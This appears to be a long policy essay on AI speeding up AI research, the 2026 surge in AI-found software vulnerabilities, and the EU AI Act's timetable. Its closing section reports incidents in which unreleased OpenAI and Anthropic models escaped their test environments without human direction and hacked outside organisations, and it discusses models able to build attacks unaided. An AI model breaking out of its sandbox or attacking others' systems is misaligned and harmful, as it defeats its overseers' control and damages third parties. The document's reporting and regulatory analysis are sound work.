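METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the causes multiply together to double the pace, AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast and everything else has made it about 1.15 times as fast. METR is confident that the cause is not faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models. But it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025. Anthropic redacted the reasons for the 80 per cent figure.

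In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous commentator nostalgebraist suggests that those other factors might have included a new kind of training. In 2024, OpenAI introduced models trained to reason through problems using large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. OpenAI's scores on the public index then began rising about twice as fast. Anthropic's rate also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to coding agents, because agents were not yet good enough. So Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later.

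This would also help explain the multiplier of 1.4 for all developers. The earlier period already includes OpenAI's acceleration, so the increase from that period to the later one is smaller.

METR's attribution concerns what keeps progress fast today, so something else could have started the acceleration. But OpenAI's faster rate continued after 2024, when agents could have contributed little, so the persistence of Anthropic's faster rate is weak evidence that AI is responsible. METR's case must rest mainly on the redacted material. OpenAI's trend would be a better public test. Its researchers now use agents all day too, so if agents are the main cause, OpenAI's scores should show a second acceleration. In nostalgebraist's reading, each company has had only one acceleration.

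A similar problem affects revenue, which might otherwise be an independent check. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing at 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic at about 10 times. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the combined growth rate rose even without either company speeding up.

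### Tadepalli's missing computers

Tadepalli accepts that AI has made Anthropic's researchers more productive, and argues that the company should therefore acquire more computers to run experiments. These computers become more valuable when researchers can think up and code many more experiments. METR ruled out training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but it did not rule out the compute used for experiments.

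Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive and the company also gives them K times as much research compute. By Greenblatt's equation, software progress becomes

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

times as fast. Labour contributes 55 per cent of the gain and compute 45 per cent, measured in logarithms so that the shares add up. Tadepalli then divides METR's 80 per cent in the same proportions.

| Cause | Share of the acceleration | Effect on the pace of progress |
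|---|---|---|
| AI making researchers more productive | 44% | 1.36 times |
| More research compute | 36% | 1.28 times |
| Unexplained | 20% | 1.15 times |

The three effects multiply to 2. The staff interviews give the argument some support. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports one researcher's remark that only ideas and compute, no longer code, were limiting the work.

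The calculation assumes that Anthropic can get more research compute at a constant price. But it has to buy scarce chips or take them from training and paying customers, so each extra chip may cost more than the last. According to Barlark, AI's share would return to 80 per cent only if the cost of an additional unit rose about 2.5 times with every doubling of research compute. If the cost rose that fast, the company would add much less compute, and its researchers would have to wait longer for results. Anthropic might also have been slow to move its chips around, but Tadepalli thinks frontier companies watch their compute too closely for this to explain the difference.

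Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it followed Tadepalli's logic, since the post infers the extra compute from what would have been profitable. The figures of 80 and 44 per cent also measure slightly different things. If Anthropic bought more computers because AI had made its researchers so productive, it is reasonable to credit AI with the result, since the purchase would not have happened without it. The distinction matters more to a regulator. Chips are much easier to count than a researcher's productivity, and if they account for a large part of the acceleration, limiting research compute would slow it, as Tadepalli concludes.

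### From a doubling to superintelligence within a year

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), published the day after METR's report, argued that a doubled pace was much more significant than it sounded. Cotra now works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own policy threshold for dramatic acceleration.

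Cotra's calculation works backwards from the doubling to the speed of the researchers:

1. Overall progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply all the extra speed. They must improve three times as fast if they used to provide half of all progress, or 2.5 times if they provided two-thirds. To allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
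2. Better algorithms come from labour and experiments. Cotra gives the two equal weight and assumes that AI increases only labour. Labour then has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which gives 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Researchers therefore need more and more help just to keep up the new pace, and after several months of this Cotra puts the necessary gain at about 10 times.

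Cotra compares a tenfold gain to a researcher living ten days for every day that passes outside. Staff at Anthropic report a similar gain, twelvefold, which Cotra counts as support.

Tadepalli's argument weakens the second step most. If research compute increased in line with labour, each would have to rise only 2 to 3 times, and no squaring is necessary. That range agrees better with Kwa's lower bound and the survey answers than with the estimates by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic has not published how much its research compute has grown, and knowing this would help a lot in determining whether its researchers are working three times as fast or ten.

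If the acceleration compounds, Cotra adds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year.

How quickly AI progress accelerates depends on how much progress it takes to double the speed again. Suppose progress now runs at twice the old pace, and the speed doubles each time AI advances by a fixed amount, measured in years of progress at the old pace. The table shows how long it would take to reach four times the old pace, and how long to make the progress that would have taken ten years at the old pace.

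| Old progress needed for each doubling of speed | Time to reach a multiplier of 4 | Time to make ten years of old progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | about 4 months | about 9 months |
| 2 years | about 9 months | about 17 months |
| 4 years | about 17 months | about 29 months |
| The speed never doubles again | never | 5 years |

Ten years of progress is an arbitrary target, and nobody knows how much superintelligence would require. But the first and last rows both start from the same doubled pace, so METR's central estimate alone can't settle which forecast is right. Telling them apart requires evidence of whether the speed is still rising. In nostalgebraist's reading of the public scores, Anthropic's trend has been roughly straight since the change in late 2025, which fits the last row. The data are too sparse to rule out a gentle upward curve.

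METR did find some support for compounding. It saw no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that judgement too. Mowshowitz also quotes Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data on research automation, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

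The same assessment found that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though Anthropic's researchers spoke of "signs of life" that this might soon change. Until it does, people have to choose or approve most of the important steps, so the loop can't run much faster than they can work.

### Research without an answer key

On 20 November, METR released new test results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR's best-known chart rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a person takes to do them. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

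Adding long tasks and open-ended tasks makes testing harder. To find out how long a person needs for a month-long task, someone has to spend a month on it. An open-ended task has no single right answer, so experts must judge each attempt, and they may disagree.

AI did much worse on the tasks that called for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, which is part of its staff's job, and the staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

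In two case studies from July 2026, agents attempted open-ended AI research, and reviewers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6. Two attempts are too few to establish a success rate, and companies have since released stronger models. The case studies are more useful as examples of work that benchmarks leave out than as a measure of what agents can do in December.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses larger-scale evidence from OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. Naam compared the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time inside those companies with the length that benchmark scores would predict for the same models. The predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. For the best models available at the start of September, a reconstruction from benchmarks gave 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's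 internal figure, so OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark-based forecasts would suggest.

Yet in September OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both findings can be true, because a system may finish some well-defined multi-day tasks and still fail at more than a fifth of the short, messy requests that researchers make during an ordinary day.

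Naam discusses several objections. One is that some real requests may be impossible, so even a perfect agent would fail them and the measured task length would be too short. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. This is hard to assess because Anthropic has not published comparable data. Naam calls its secrecy irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace soon.

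This evidence weakens the case for full automation more than it weakens METR's main finding. An agent that fails often can still save time if a researcher can discard its failures quickly. Barlark quotes an Anthropic employee who says people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which ones work. But that method works only if someone can recognise the good result, and the tests of judgement suggest that AI is still poor at this.

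### From delegated tasks to an intelligence explosion

In September 2026, Narayanan argued that people confuse four things: delegating tasks to AI, automating a whole process, making faster progress and setting off an intelligence explosion. He cited software engineering as a precedent, since programmers can hand over much of their coding but still have to decide what to build and whether the result is good enough.

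The year's measurements support the distinction, but they give different answers for each part:

| Claim | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Researchers delegate tasks to AI | Very strong: at Anthropic, eight times as much merged code per day |
| AI has automated the research process | Evidence against: people still set priorities and judge results |
| Progress is faster | Good for benchmarks at Anthropic: about 2 times, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 |
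| An intelligence explosion has begun | None yet: this would require the speed to keep rising |

Narayanan's argument is only partly reassuring, because the table suggests that Anthropic's progress doubled in pace before AI automated the research process. If AI caused most of that speedup, institutions can lose half their time to respond while people still make all the important decisions in the laboratory. The software precedent gives more reason to doubt that an explosion is imminent than to expect progress to return to its old pace.

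The normal-technology view would be much harder to defend if Anthropic's speed multiplier reached 4 during 2027 without a matching increase in research compute, because AI labour would then be the most likely cause. The view would also be harder to defend if METR's staff began to use tests that AI had designed without help, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to improve slowly at open-ended work of this kind. A second acceleration at OpenAI would be evidence against the idea that both companies got only a one-time gain from a new training method.

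The strongest evidence against rapid compounding would be a multiplier that stayed near 2 through 2027 while agents kept improving and companies kept buying computers. Evidence that research compute explained most of the 2026 acceleration would also count against it, because companies have to pay for each increase in compute, whereas better AI could in principle produce further improvements itself. Cotra's estimate of a tenfold gain would then be too high, even if METR's estimate of a doubling was right.

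Companies could publish much of the necessary data now. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) covers how much its staff use agents, what this costs relative to human labour, how researchers divide their time and how OpenAI's models score on the capability index. Data on the growth of each company's research compute would be the most useful addition.

This is urgent if compounding is strong, because METR needed eleven weeks of access and a year of scores to detect a doubling. If the speed doubled again each time AI advanced by what used to be a year's progress, AI would make what used to be a decade's progress before METR could collect another year of scores.

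## The surge of software vulnerabilities in 2026

Software security shows how institutions cope when an AI capability arrives quickly. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to misuse a program, and AI became good at finding such flaws in under two years. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found less than 20 per cent of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and more than 85 per cent in 2026. The resulting harm depends largely on how quickly people repair their software.

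Publicly known flaws receive a number in a shared catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), an article on a German technology site, reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November, while another tracker counted 48,150 for the whole of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the surge to AI. Part of it is administrative, according to the public scoreboard Zero Day Clock, because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers. But Google's threat analysts found that monthly disclosures doubled between January and August, from 5,045 to 10,740, which the administrative change would hardly explain.

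### Why finding flaws is faster than fixing them

Someone finds a software flaw and reports it to the software's maintainers, who release a fix for users to install. AI speeds up finding flaws the most, because a company can run many copies of a model without asking anyone else to change how they work. Someone has to check each report, since the model may be wrong. AI can draft a fix, but a maintainer still has to make sure it works and breaks nothing else. Then every organisation that uses the software has to install the fix, often after testing it on its own systems. If AI finds flaws ten times as fast and maintainers fix them only twice as fast, the backlog of unfixed flaws grows.

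Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started on 7 April 2026, shows where the queue forms. Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source developers access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released publicly, to find and fix flaws in important software. The company also searches open-source software for flaws and records them in a public ledger. The table uses the totals Anthropic (2026) published on its dashboard on 2 November.

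| Step | Who does most of the work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find | AI | 37,966 possible flaws |
| Check | Outside security firms | 6,376 reviewed, 6,009 judged real |
| Report | Anthropic and the firms | 5,087 reports to 680 projects |
| Fix | Maintainers | 629 fixes released |
| Install | Everyone who uses the software | Unknown |

The outside firms had checked only a sixth of the possible flaws, and Anthropic says human review limits the pace. The company now sends many findings to maintainers without that check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for everything. These make up 63 per cent of the reports, so maintainers do more of the checking themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. By early November he had examined 34 of them and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, according to Poireault (2026),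 in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

Critics put the number of fixes well below Anthropic's 629. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217, and Poireault reports that another 4,866 flaws had gone to maintainers. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) attributes the difference to Anthropic counting every fix that maintainers have released, while the 217 are only the entries marked "fixed" in the ledger. Depending on the count used, maintainers have fixed 4 or 12 per cent of the flaws Anthropic reported. Neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found in their own products and fixed quietly.

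The trend is more informative than either percentage. A post archived by Openwall (2026) preserves the dashboard's totals from May.

| Anthropic's reports to maintainers | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Not yet fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share fixed doubled, but the backlog tripled. Maintainers released about 100 fixes a month over this period. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic sent nothing more. That estimate is probably too high because many unchecked reports will need no security fix, like most of those Stenberg examined, though maintainers also need time to reject false reports.

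VulnCheck reports a bleaker trend, with only 15 more flaws marked as fixed between early September and early November. But the status labels may be out of date, because Anthropic updates its ledger in occasional batches. The number of duplicates in the ledger also jumped from two to 1,670, which VulnCheck treats as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports are pending. However, *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of Anthropic's own findings, so the jump is evidence of untidy records, not of rediscovery by outsiders.

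Better checking may shorten the queue. KIberblick runs a small AI-assisted search for vulnerabilities, and it checks every finding and attaches evidence before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of its 120 reports. The reports went to 15 projects, an average of eight each. Anthropic's average is about the same, so the volume per project doesn't explain the difference in fix rates. The comparison is rough, since KIberblick is describing its own service and may have chosen more responsive projects.

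### What attackers have done so far

Attackers still exploit only about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, but the number of recorded flaws has doubled, so the number exploited has roughly doubled too. VulnCheck had listed 1,363 exploited flaws for 2026 by mid-November. Google, which counts only flaws both disclosed and exploited within the period, found 141 in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, a rise of about two-thirds in the monthly rate, according to Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives Google's figure for the growth in exploitation as almost 100 per cent.

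The share of recorded flaws that are exploited is also a poor measure of safety, because the two counts behind it grow for different reasons. Zero Day Clock does not divide exploited flaws by total CVEs, since wider access to CVE numbers adds to the total without adding to the list of exploited flaws. If some of the new entries would have gone unrecorded a few years ago, a constant 1.4 per cent means that the exploited share has risen among the kinds of flaws that people used to record.

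Attackers are also getting faster. Among exploited flaws, the median time from publication to attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that, according to Moody's, exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. In the terms used earlier, the time to attack is the response window and the time to patch is the response lag. A typical organisation would have gone from patching about 30 days before an attack to patching about 10 days after it. The figures come from different firms and probably cover different flaws, so the exact gap is unreliable, but the drop was large enough to matter to any organisation that takes about three months to patch.

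Google found that the rise came mainly from attacks on flaws that already had fixes, rather than on previously unknown ones. For example, an AI research agent discovered a serious flaw in software from the security company BeyondTrust. Google saw one group exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within a week. The users at risk had not yet installed the fix, so helping maintainers write fixes faster would not have protected them.

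### Did defenders absorb the shock?

On the optimistic reading, institutions mostly kept pace. In their May essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with fuzzers, programs that test software automatically and have long been able to find flaws on a scale that people can't match. Anyone could download fuzzers, including criminals, but defenders gained more from them because they had better access to their own systems and paid for much of the tools' development. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that early computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage and that teenagers brought down leading websites. Companies responded by building better browsers and operating systems, paying people to report flaws and improving how they distributed fixes, and governments did not restrict computers.

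Some of the 2026 record fits this account. Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October than in any earlier full year. Wilson (2026) warns in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little* that such totals mislead, since some flaws are far easier to exploit than others. But the totals show that a rich company can fix many more flaws than it used to. Attackers have also exploited few of the flaws AI has found. In July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them. By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic and knew of attacks on only two.

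Several organisations also changed their rules within months. In June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA told federal agencies to set deadlines by risk, with as little as three days for the most dangerous flaws. In October, curl began to handle less serious reports in public so that more people could help. In November, Anthropic shortened the time it gives maintainers before it publishes a flaw, from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the old period rested on the assumption that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw soon, and that this assumption is no longer safe.

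On the pessimistic reading, these changes shortened deadlines without giving most people more capacity to meet them. By November, some serious flaws that Anthropic was tracking had passed even the 90-day deadline without being published, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days. Anthropic also concedes that some flaws, such as those in critical infrastructure, can't be fixed in 30 or 45 days, and will negotiate a timetable for them. In May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down to give them more time to design fixes, according to an article reposted on longform.social. Anthropic will also publish full technical details 30 days after a fix appears, down from 45. An organisation that takes three months to install the fix would be exposed for two months after the details are published.

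The comparison with fuzzers is also incomplete because it mainly covers finding flaws rather than exploiting them. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as the first model able to develop sophisticated attacks without human help. Many poorly defended targets used to be safe because few attackers had the skill to exploit them, and such a model could remove that protection. If so, the low level of harm so far may be due more to criminals' habits, or to luck, than to defenders' efforts.

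Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, all of which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as poorly defended, would suffer first. The deadlines in CISA's directive bind only federal agencies. A school district has no such deadline and probably no team that could meet one. The main public counts cover flaws, not victims, so they don't show whether a district that was a month behind last year is now three months behind.

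Better data could separate the two readings:

- **The fate of the backlog.** If attackers rarely exploit flaws that maintainers already know about, most of the backlog is probably harmless. If they increasingly do, delay is causing the harm. Anthropic's ledger would help to test this, because it contains a dated, coded fingerprint of each finding, which anyone can check once the details are public.
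- **Installation times by type of organisation.** The optimistic reading needs hospitals and schools to be keeping up, and Microsoft's output says nothing about them.
- **Losses.** Days of cancelled treatment, closed schools and money paid to criminals would show whether twice as many exploited flaws means twice as much damage.
- **Rediscovery.** Anthropic says that different people now find the same flaw more often, but gives no rate. If the rate is low, a flaw can wait safely for months, and if it is high, every unfixed report is urgent.

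The second and third items matter most, because the first and last concern only the early steps of the process. The evidence so far suggests that large software companies have adapted while volunteer maintainers are falling behind. Nobody has published enough to judge the organisations with the fewest staff.

### Why slow diffusion does not stop misuse

Slow diffusion offers little protection here because, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede, attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. A criminal can start using a new model on the day it appears, without retraining staff or satisfying a regulator. Criminals also don't need the level of reliability that hospitals require before adopting AI, since a failed attempt may set them back very little.

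Defenders, meanwhile, face the usual obstacles to adopting AI. A hospital that wants to use AI to look for weaknesses in its network has to find the money, approve the tool and train someone to act on the results. Slow diffusion can therefore make misuse worse by delaying defenders more than attackers.

A developer can try to give defenders a head start by restricting a model's release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in May that this gives defenders little extra time, because openly available models were at most a few months behind the best private ones. This is one reason they prefer resilience to limits on what companies release. Their estimate of the gap held up well. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3, a model with similar abilities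 that anyone can download, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Defenders used those months to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, but fixing them was slower. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that in early September, when the head start was ending, Anthropic's ledger marked 202 flaws as fixed. That count excludes the partners' own repairs, which may have been the larger benefit.

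A five-month head start is about 150 days. If a maintainer takes the full 90 days to release a fix and users take another 90 to install it, the process lasts 180 days, a month longer than the head start, even if somebody finds and reports the flaw on the first day. If the maintainer meets the new 30-day deadline, the total falls to 120 days, a month shorter than the head start. A restricted release can therefore protect people whose software gets prompt fixes, but it offers much less to anyone waiting behind 4,458 other reports.

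A restriction also covers only one company's model. The 442 CVE entries that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic were about half a per cent of the year's total, so most of the surge came from people using other tools. Mythos Preview may have found more important flaws than those tools, but keeping it private could not have prevented the surge in reports.

Wider access to these abilities had not led to a visible disaster by early October. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) relays Nathan Lambert's observation that, more than a month after the model's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert considers this a reason to doubt the case for banning open models. But the lack of attributed attacks is weak evidence of safety, because victims often can't tell which model an attacker used, and half of the flaws exploited in early 2026 took more than 80 days to come under attack.

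## The timetable of the EU AI Act

CISA and curl changed their rules within months of the surge in software flaws. Lawmakers usually take longer. The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for models like those behind ChatGPT in August 2026, 64 months later.

### From proposal to enforcement

The dates in the table from August 2024 onwards come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

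| Date | Event | Months after the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on a text that covers general-purpose models | 32 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 40 |
| February 2025 | The first prohibitions apply | 46 |
| August 2025 | Developers of general-purpose models have duties | 52 |
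| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 64 |
| December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | 80 |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products apply | 88 |

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by what people use them for. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and so have no single use. Some member states already wanted such rules before ChatGPT appeared, but its release made them urgent. Negotiators spent much of 2023 adding a chapter on these models to a draft that was already two years old.

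The EU's response lag for general-purpose models is more fairly measured from ChatGPT's release, which makes it 45 months rather than 64. METR estimates that Anthropic's models now progress at twice their former pace. If AI in general progressed that fast throughout a 45-month lag, it would advance as far as it would have in seven and a half years at the old pace.

The EU spent only 21 of those 45 months negotiating and passing the law. Lawmakers chose to phase it in over the other 24, with one year before developers had any duties and another before the Commission could enforce them. The EU could therefore have more than halved the lag without negotiating any faster. Some of the wait was useful, though. Cleary Gottlieb's *EU AI Act* (2025) notes that the Commission's guidelines and a code of practice for developers appeared only shortly before the duties began. It adds that the Commission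 can't enforce the rules for models already on the market until August 2027.

The second year is harder to defend. Until August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, could engage with developers only informally (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The Commission planned to rely in the meantime on alerts from a panel of independent scientists (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*). But it did not appoint the panel's 60 experts until June 2026, ten months into the twelve-month gap (European Commission, 2026, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*).

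Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, during this gap. The privacy association IAPP reports that Anthropic turned down a meeting about the model with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson said the EU would make sure it got access, if needed, once its powers began in August. Anthropic later offered the agency access, according to the news service Agence Europe. But by August, when the Commission could insist on access, most of the five-month head start that Anthropic had given defenders was over.

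### Rules for uses and rules for developers

Most of the Act regulates uses of AI according to their risk. It bans a few, such as systems that score people's social behaviour, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the stand-alone high-risk uses. A second high-risk group is AI inside products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and machinery. National authorities enforce most of these rules, and many of them already oversee the relevant field. This part of the Act resembles the sectoral governance that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer.

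The chapter on general-purpose models applies directly to their developers, whatever customers do with the models. All developers must document their models. Those with the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* sets out. The AI Office itself supervises the developers.

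The EU drafted the rules for high-risk uses first, but they will apply last. Under the original timetable, they would have applied to stand-alone high-risk systems in August 2026 and to those built into products a year later. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a simplification package the Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed the first date by 16 months and the second by 12. The dates for the general-purpose chapter did not change. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the main reason for the delay was to give companies the necessary technical standards and guidelines before the requirements took effect. The law firm Cooley dates the package's entry into force to 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for stand-alone systems.

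Rules about uses have to wait for standards because a hiring tool, an exam-marking system and a surgical robot can fail in different ways, and companies need to know what counts as safe for each. The general-purpose chapter covers far fewer companies, and they could help write their own code of practice. The EU took longer to apply existing sectoral institutions to AI than to build a new office to supervise developers, which is a difficulty for anyone who prefers sectoral governance because its institutions already exist. The delay postpones the safeguards written specifically for AI, but people still have some protection under other laws. A bank that uses AI to refuse a loan, for example, must still obey data-protection and discrimination law.

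EU lawmakers can also move quickly. The package took eight months from proposal to law, against 40 for the original Act. Besides granting delays, it bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or material depicting child sexual abuse. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the ban starts on 2 December 2026, about 13 months after the Commission proposed the package. The Act's first prohibitions started 46 months after the Act was proposed. Lawmakers probably found it easier to agree on a narrow ban of something almost everyone condemns, and on delays that companies wanted, than on a whole system of regulation.

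### What the EU can change without a new law

The Act's authors expected parts of it to age, and they gave the Commission several ways to update it.

| Instrument | Who decides | What it can change | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | The Commission | How the Commission interprets the Act; courts need not agree | Months |
| Code of practice | Independent experts, working with companies and others | Recommended ways for developers to meet their duties; signing is voluntary | About nine months for the first |
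| Delegated act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | Technical details, such as the amount of training compute that triggers the strictest duties | Months, including at least three for objections |
| Amending law | Parliament and the member states | Prohibitions, exemptions, deadlines and fines | Eight months for the 2026 package |

The strictest duties currently apply by default to models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. If a new technique made much smaller models dangerous, the Commission could lower that threshold without asking Parliament to amend the Act. It can also add high-risk uses within the areas the Act already lists. But it can't remove exemptions or add prohibitions, so the ban on sexual deepfakes needed legislation.

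Instruments that can be adopted faster are less binding. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code of practice, but signing is voluntary. The Commission can publish guidelines that settle a question in practice, but a company that disagrees can still challenge them in court for years.

### Agents that left their test environments

The first serious test of the Act concerns an exemption, which the Commission can't change by itself. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their isolated test environment without human direction and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that Anthropic's models had also hacked into three other organisations during testing. The Commission's new powers began on 2 August.

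Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that the Commission was already talking to both companies. MLex (2026) reported that by 7 September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory step under the new powers. Another incident, in which OpenAI's models had targeted a German website, came to light in the week before the MLex report.

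OpenAI and Anthropic had also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and demanded more, according to Euronews reporting relayed in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). In its requests to developers, the Commission asks, among other things, whether they run their models in environments the models can't break out of. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents and recursive self-improvement.

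On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Five months after the first disclosure, the Commission had gathered information but had not announced a formal case or a remedy.

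Whether it has a case depends on what counts as research. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development of AI that a company has not yet placed on the market or put into service. The models were under test when the incidents happened, so some lawyers think the exemption covers them. There are several arguments on the other side:

- **The tests reached the real world.** The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told MLex that the Act can't create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent escapes. However, the Act defines real-world testing as a trial that someone runs to gather data, and an accidental escape fits that definition badly.
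- **Internal use may count as placing a model on the market.** The Commission told MLex that this is possible and that it will judge each incident separately. The Act's preamble leaves out models that a company uses for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes the code for the company's next product might fail the first condition, and one that breaks into other people's computers might fail the second.
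- **The companies may have assessed the risks badly.** Stanciuc relays the view of people familiar with the matter that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This works only if the duty to assess risks already covers unreleased models, so it depends on the Commission winning one of the other arguments.

The second argument matters most for a fast takeoff. If the Act does not cover internal use, the EU could have full powers over the models a company sells but none over stronger models it keeps for research, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, thinks judging cases one by one does not give enough legal certainty. He wants the Commission to clarify its reading soon, and says the Act would need updating if the exemption turns out to be that broad. An amendment that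 moved as quickly as the 2026 package would take eight months, but it would probably take much longer if AI companies lobbied to keep the exemption.

Lawyers also disagree about what the AI Office could do if it won. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told MLex that the office can't restrict a model from the European market and that its strongest power is to impose fines. *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) lists market restriction among the new powers. The Act supports Borak, since it lets the Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Scannell is right that the penalty for refusing is a fine. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither power would have stopped an agent already inside another company's systems.

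### A conference that rewrote its rules

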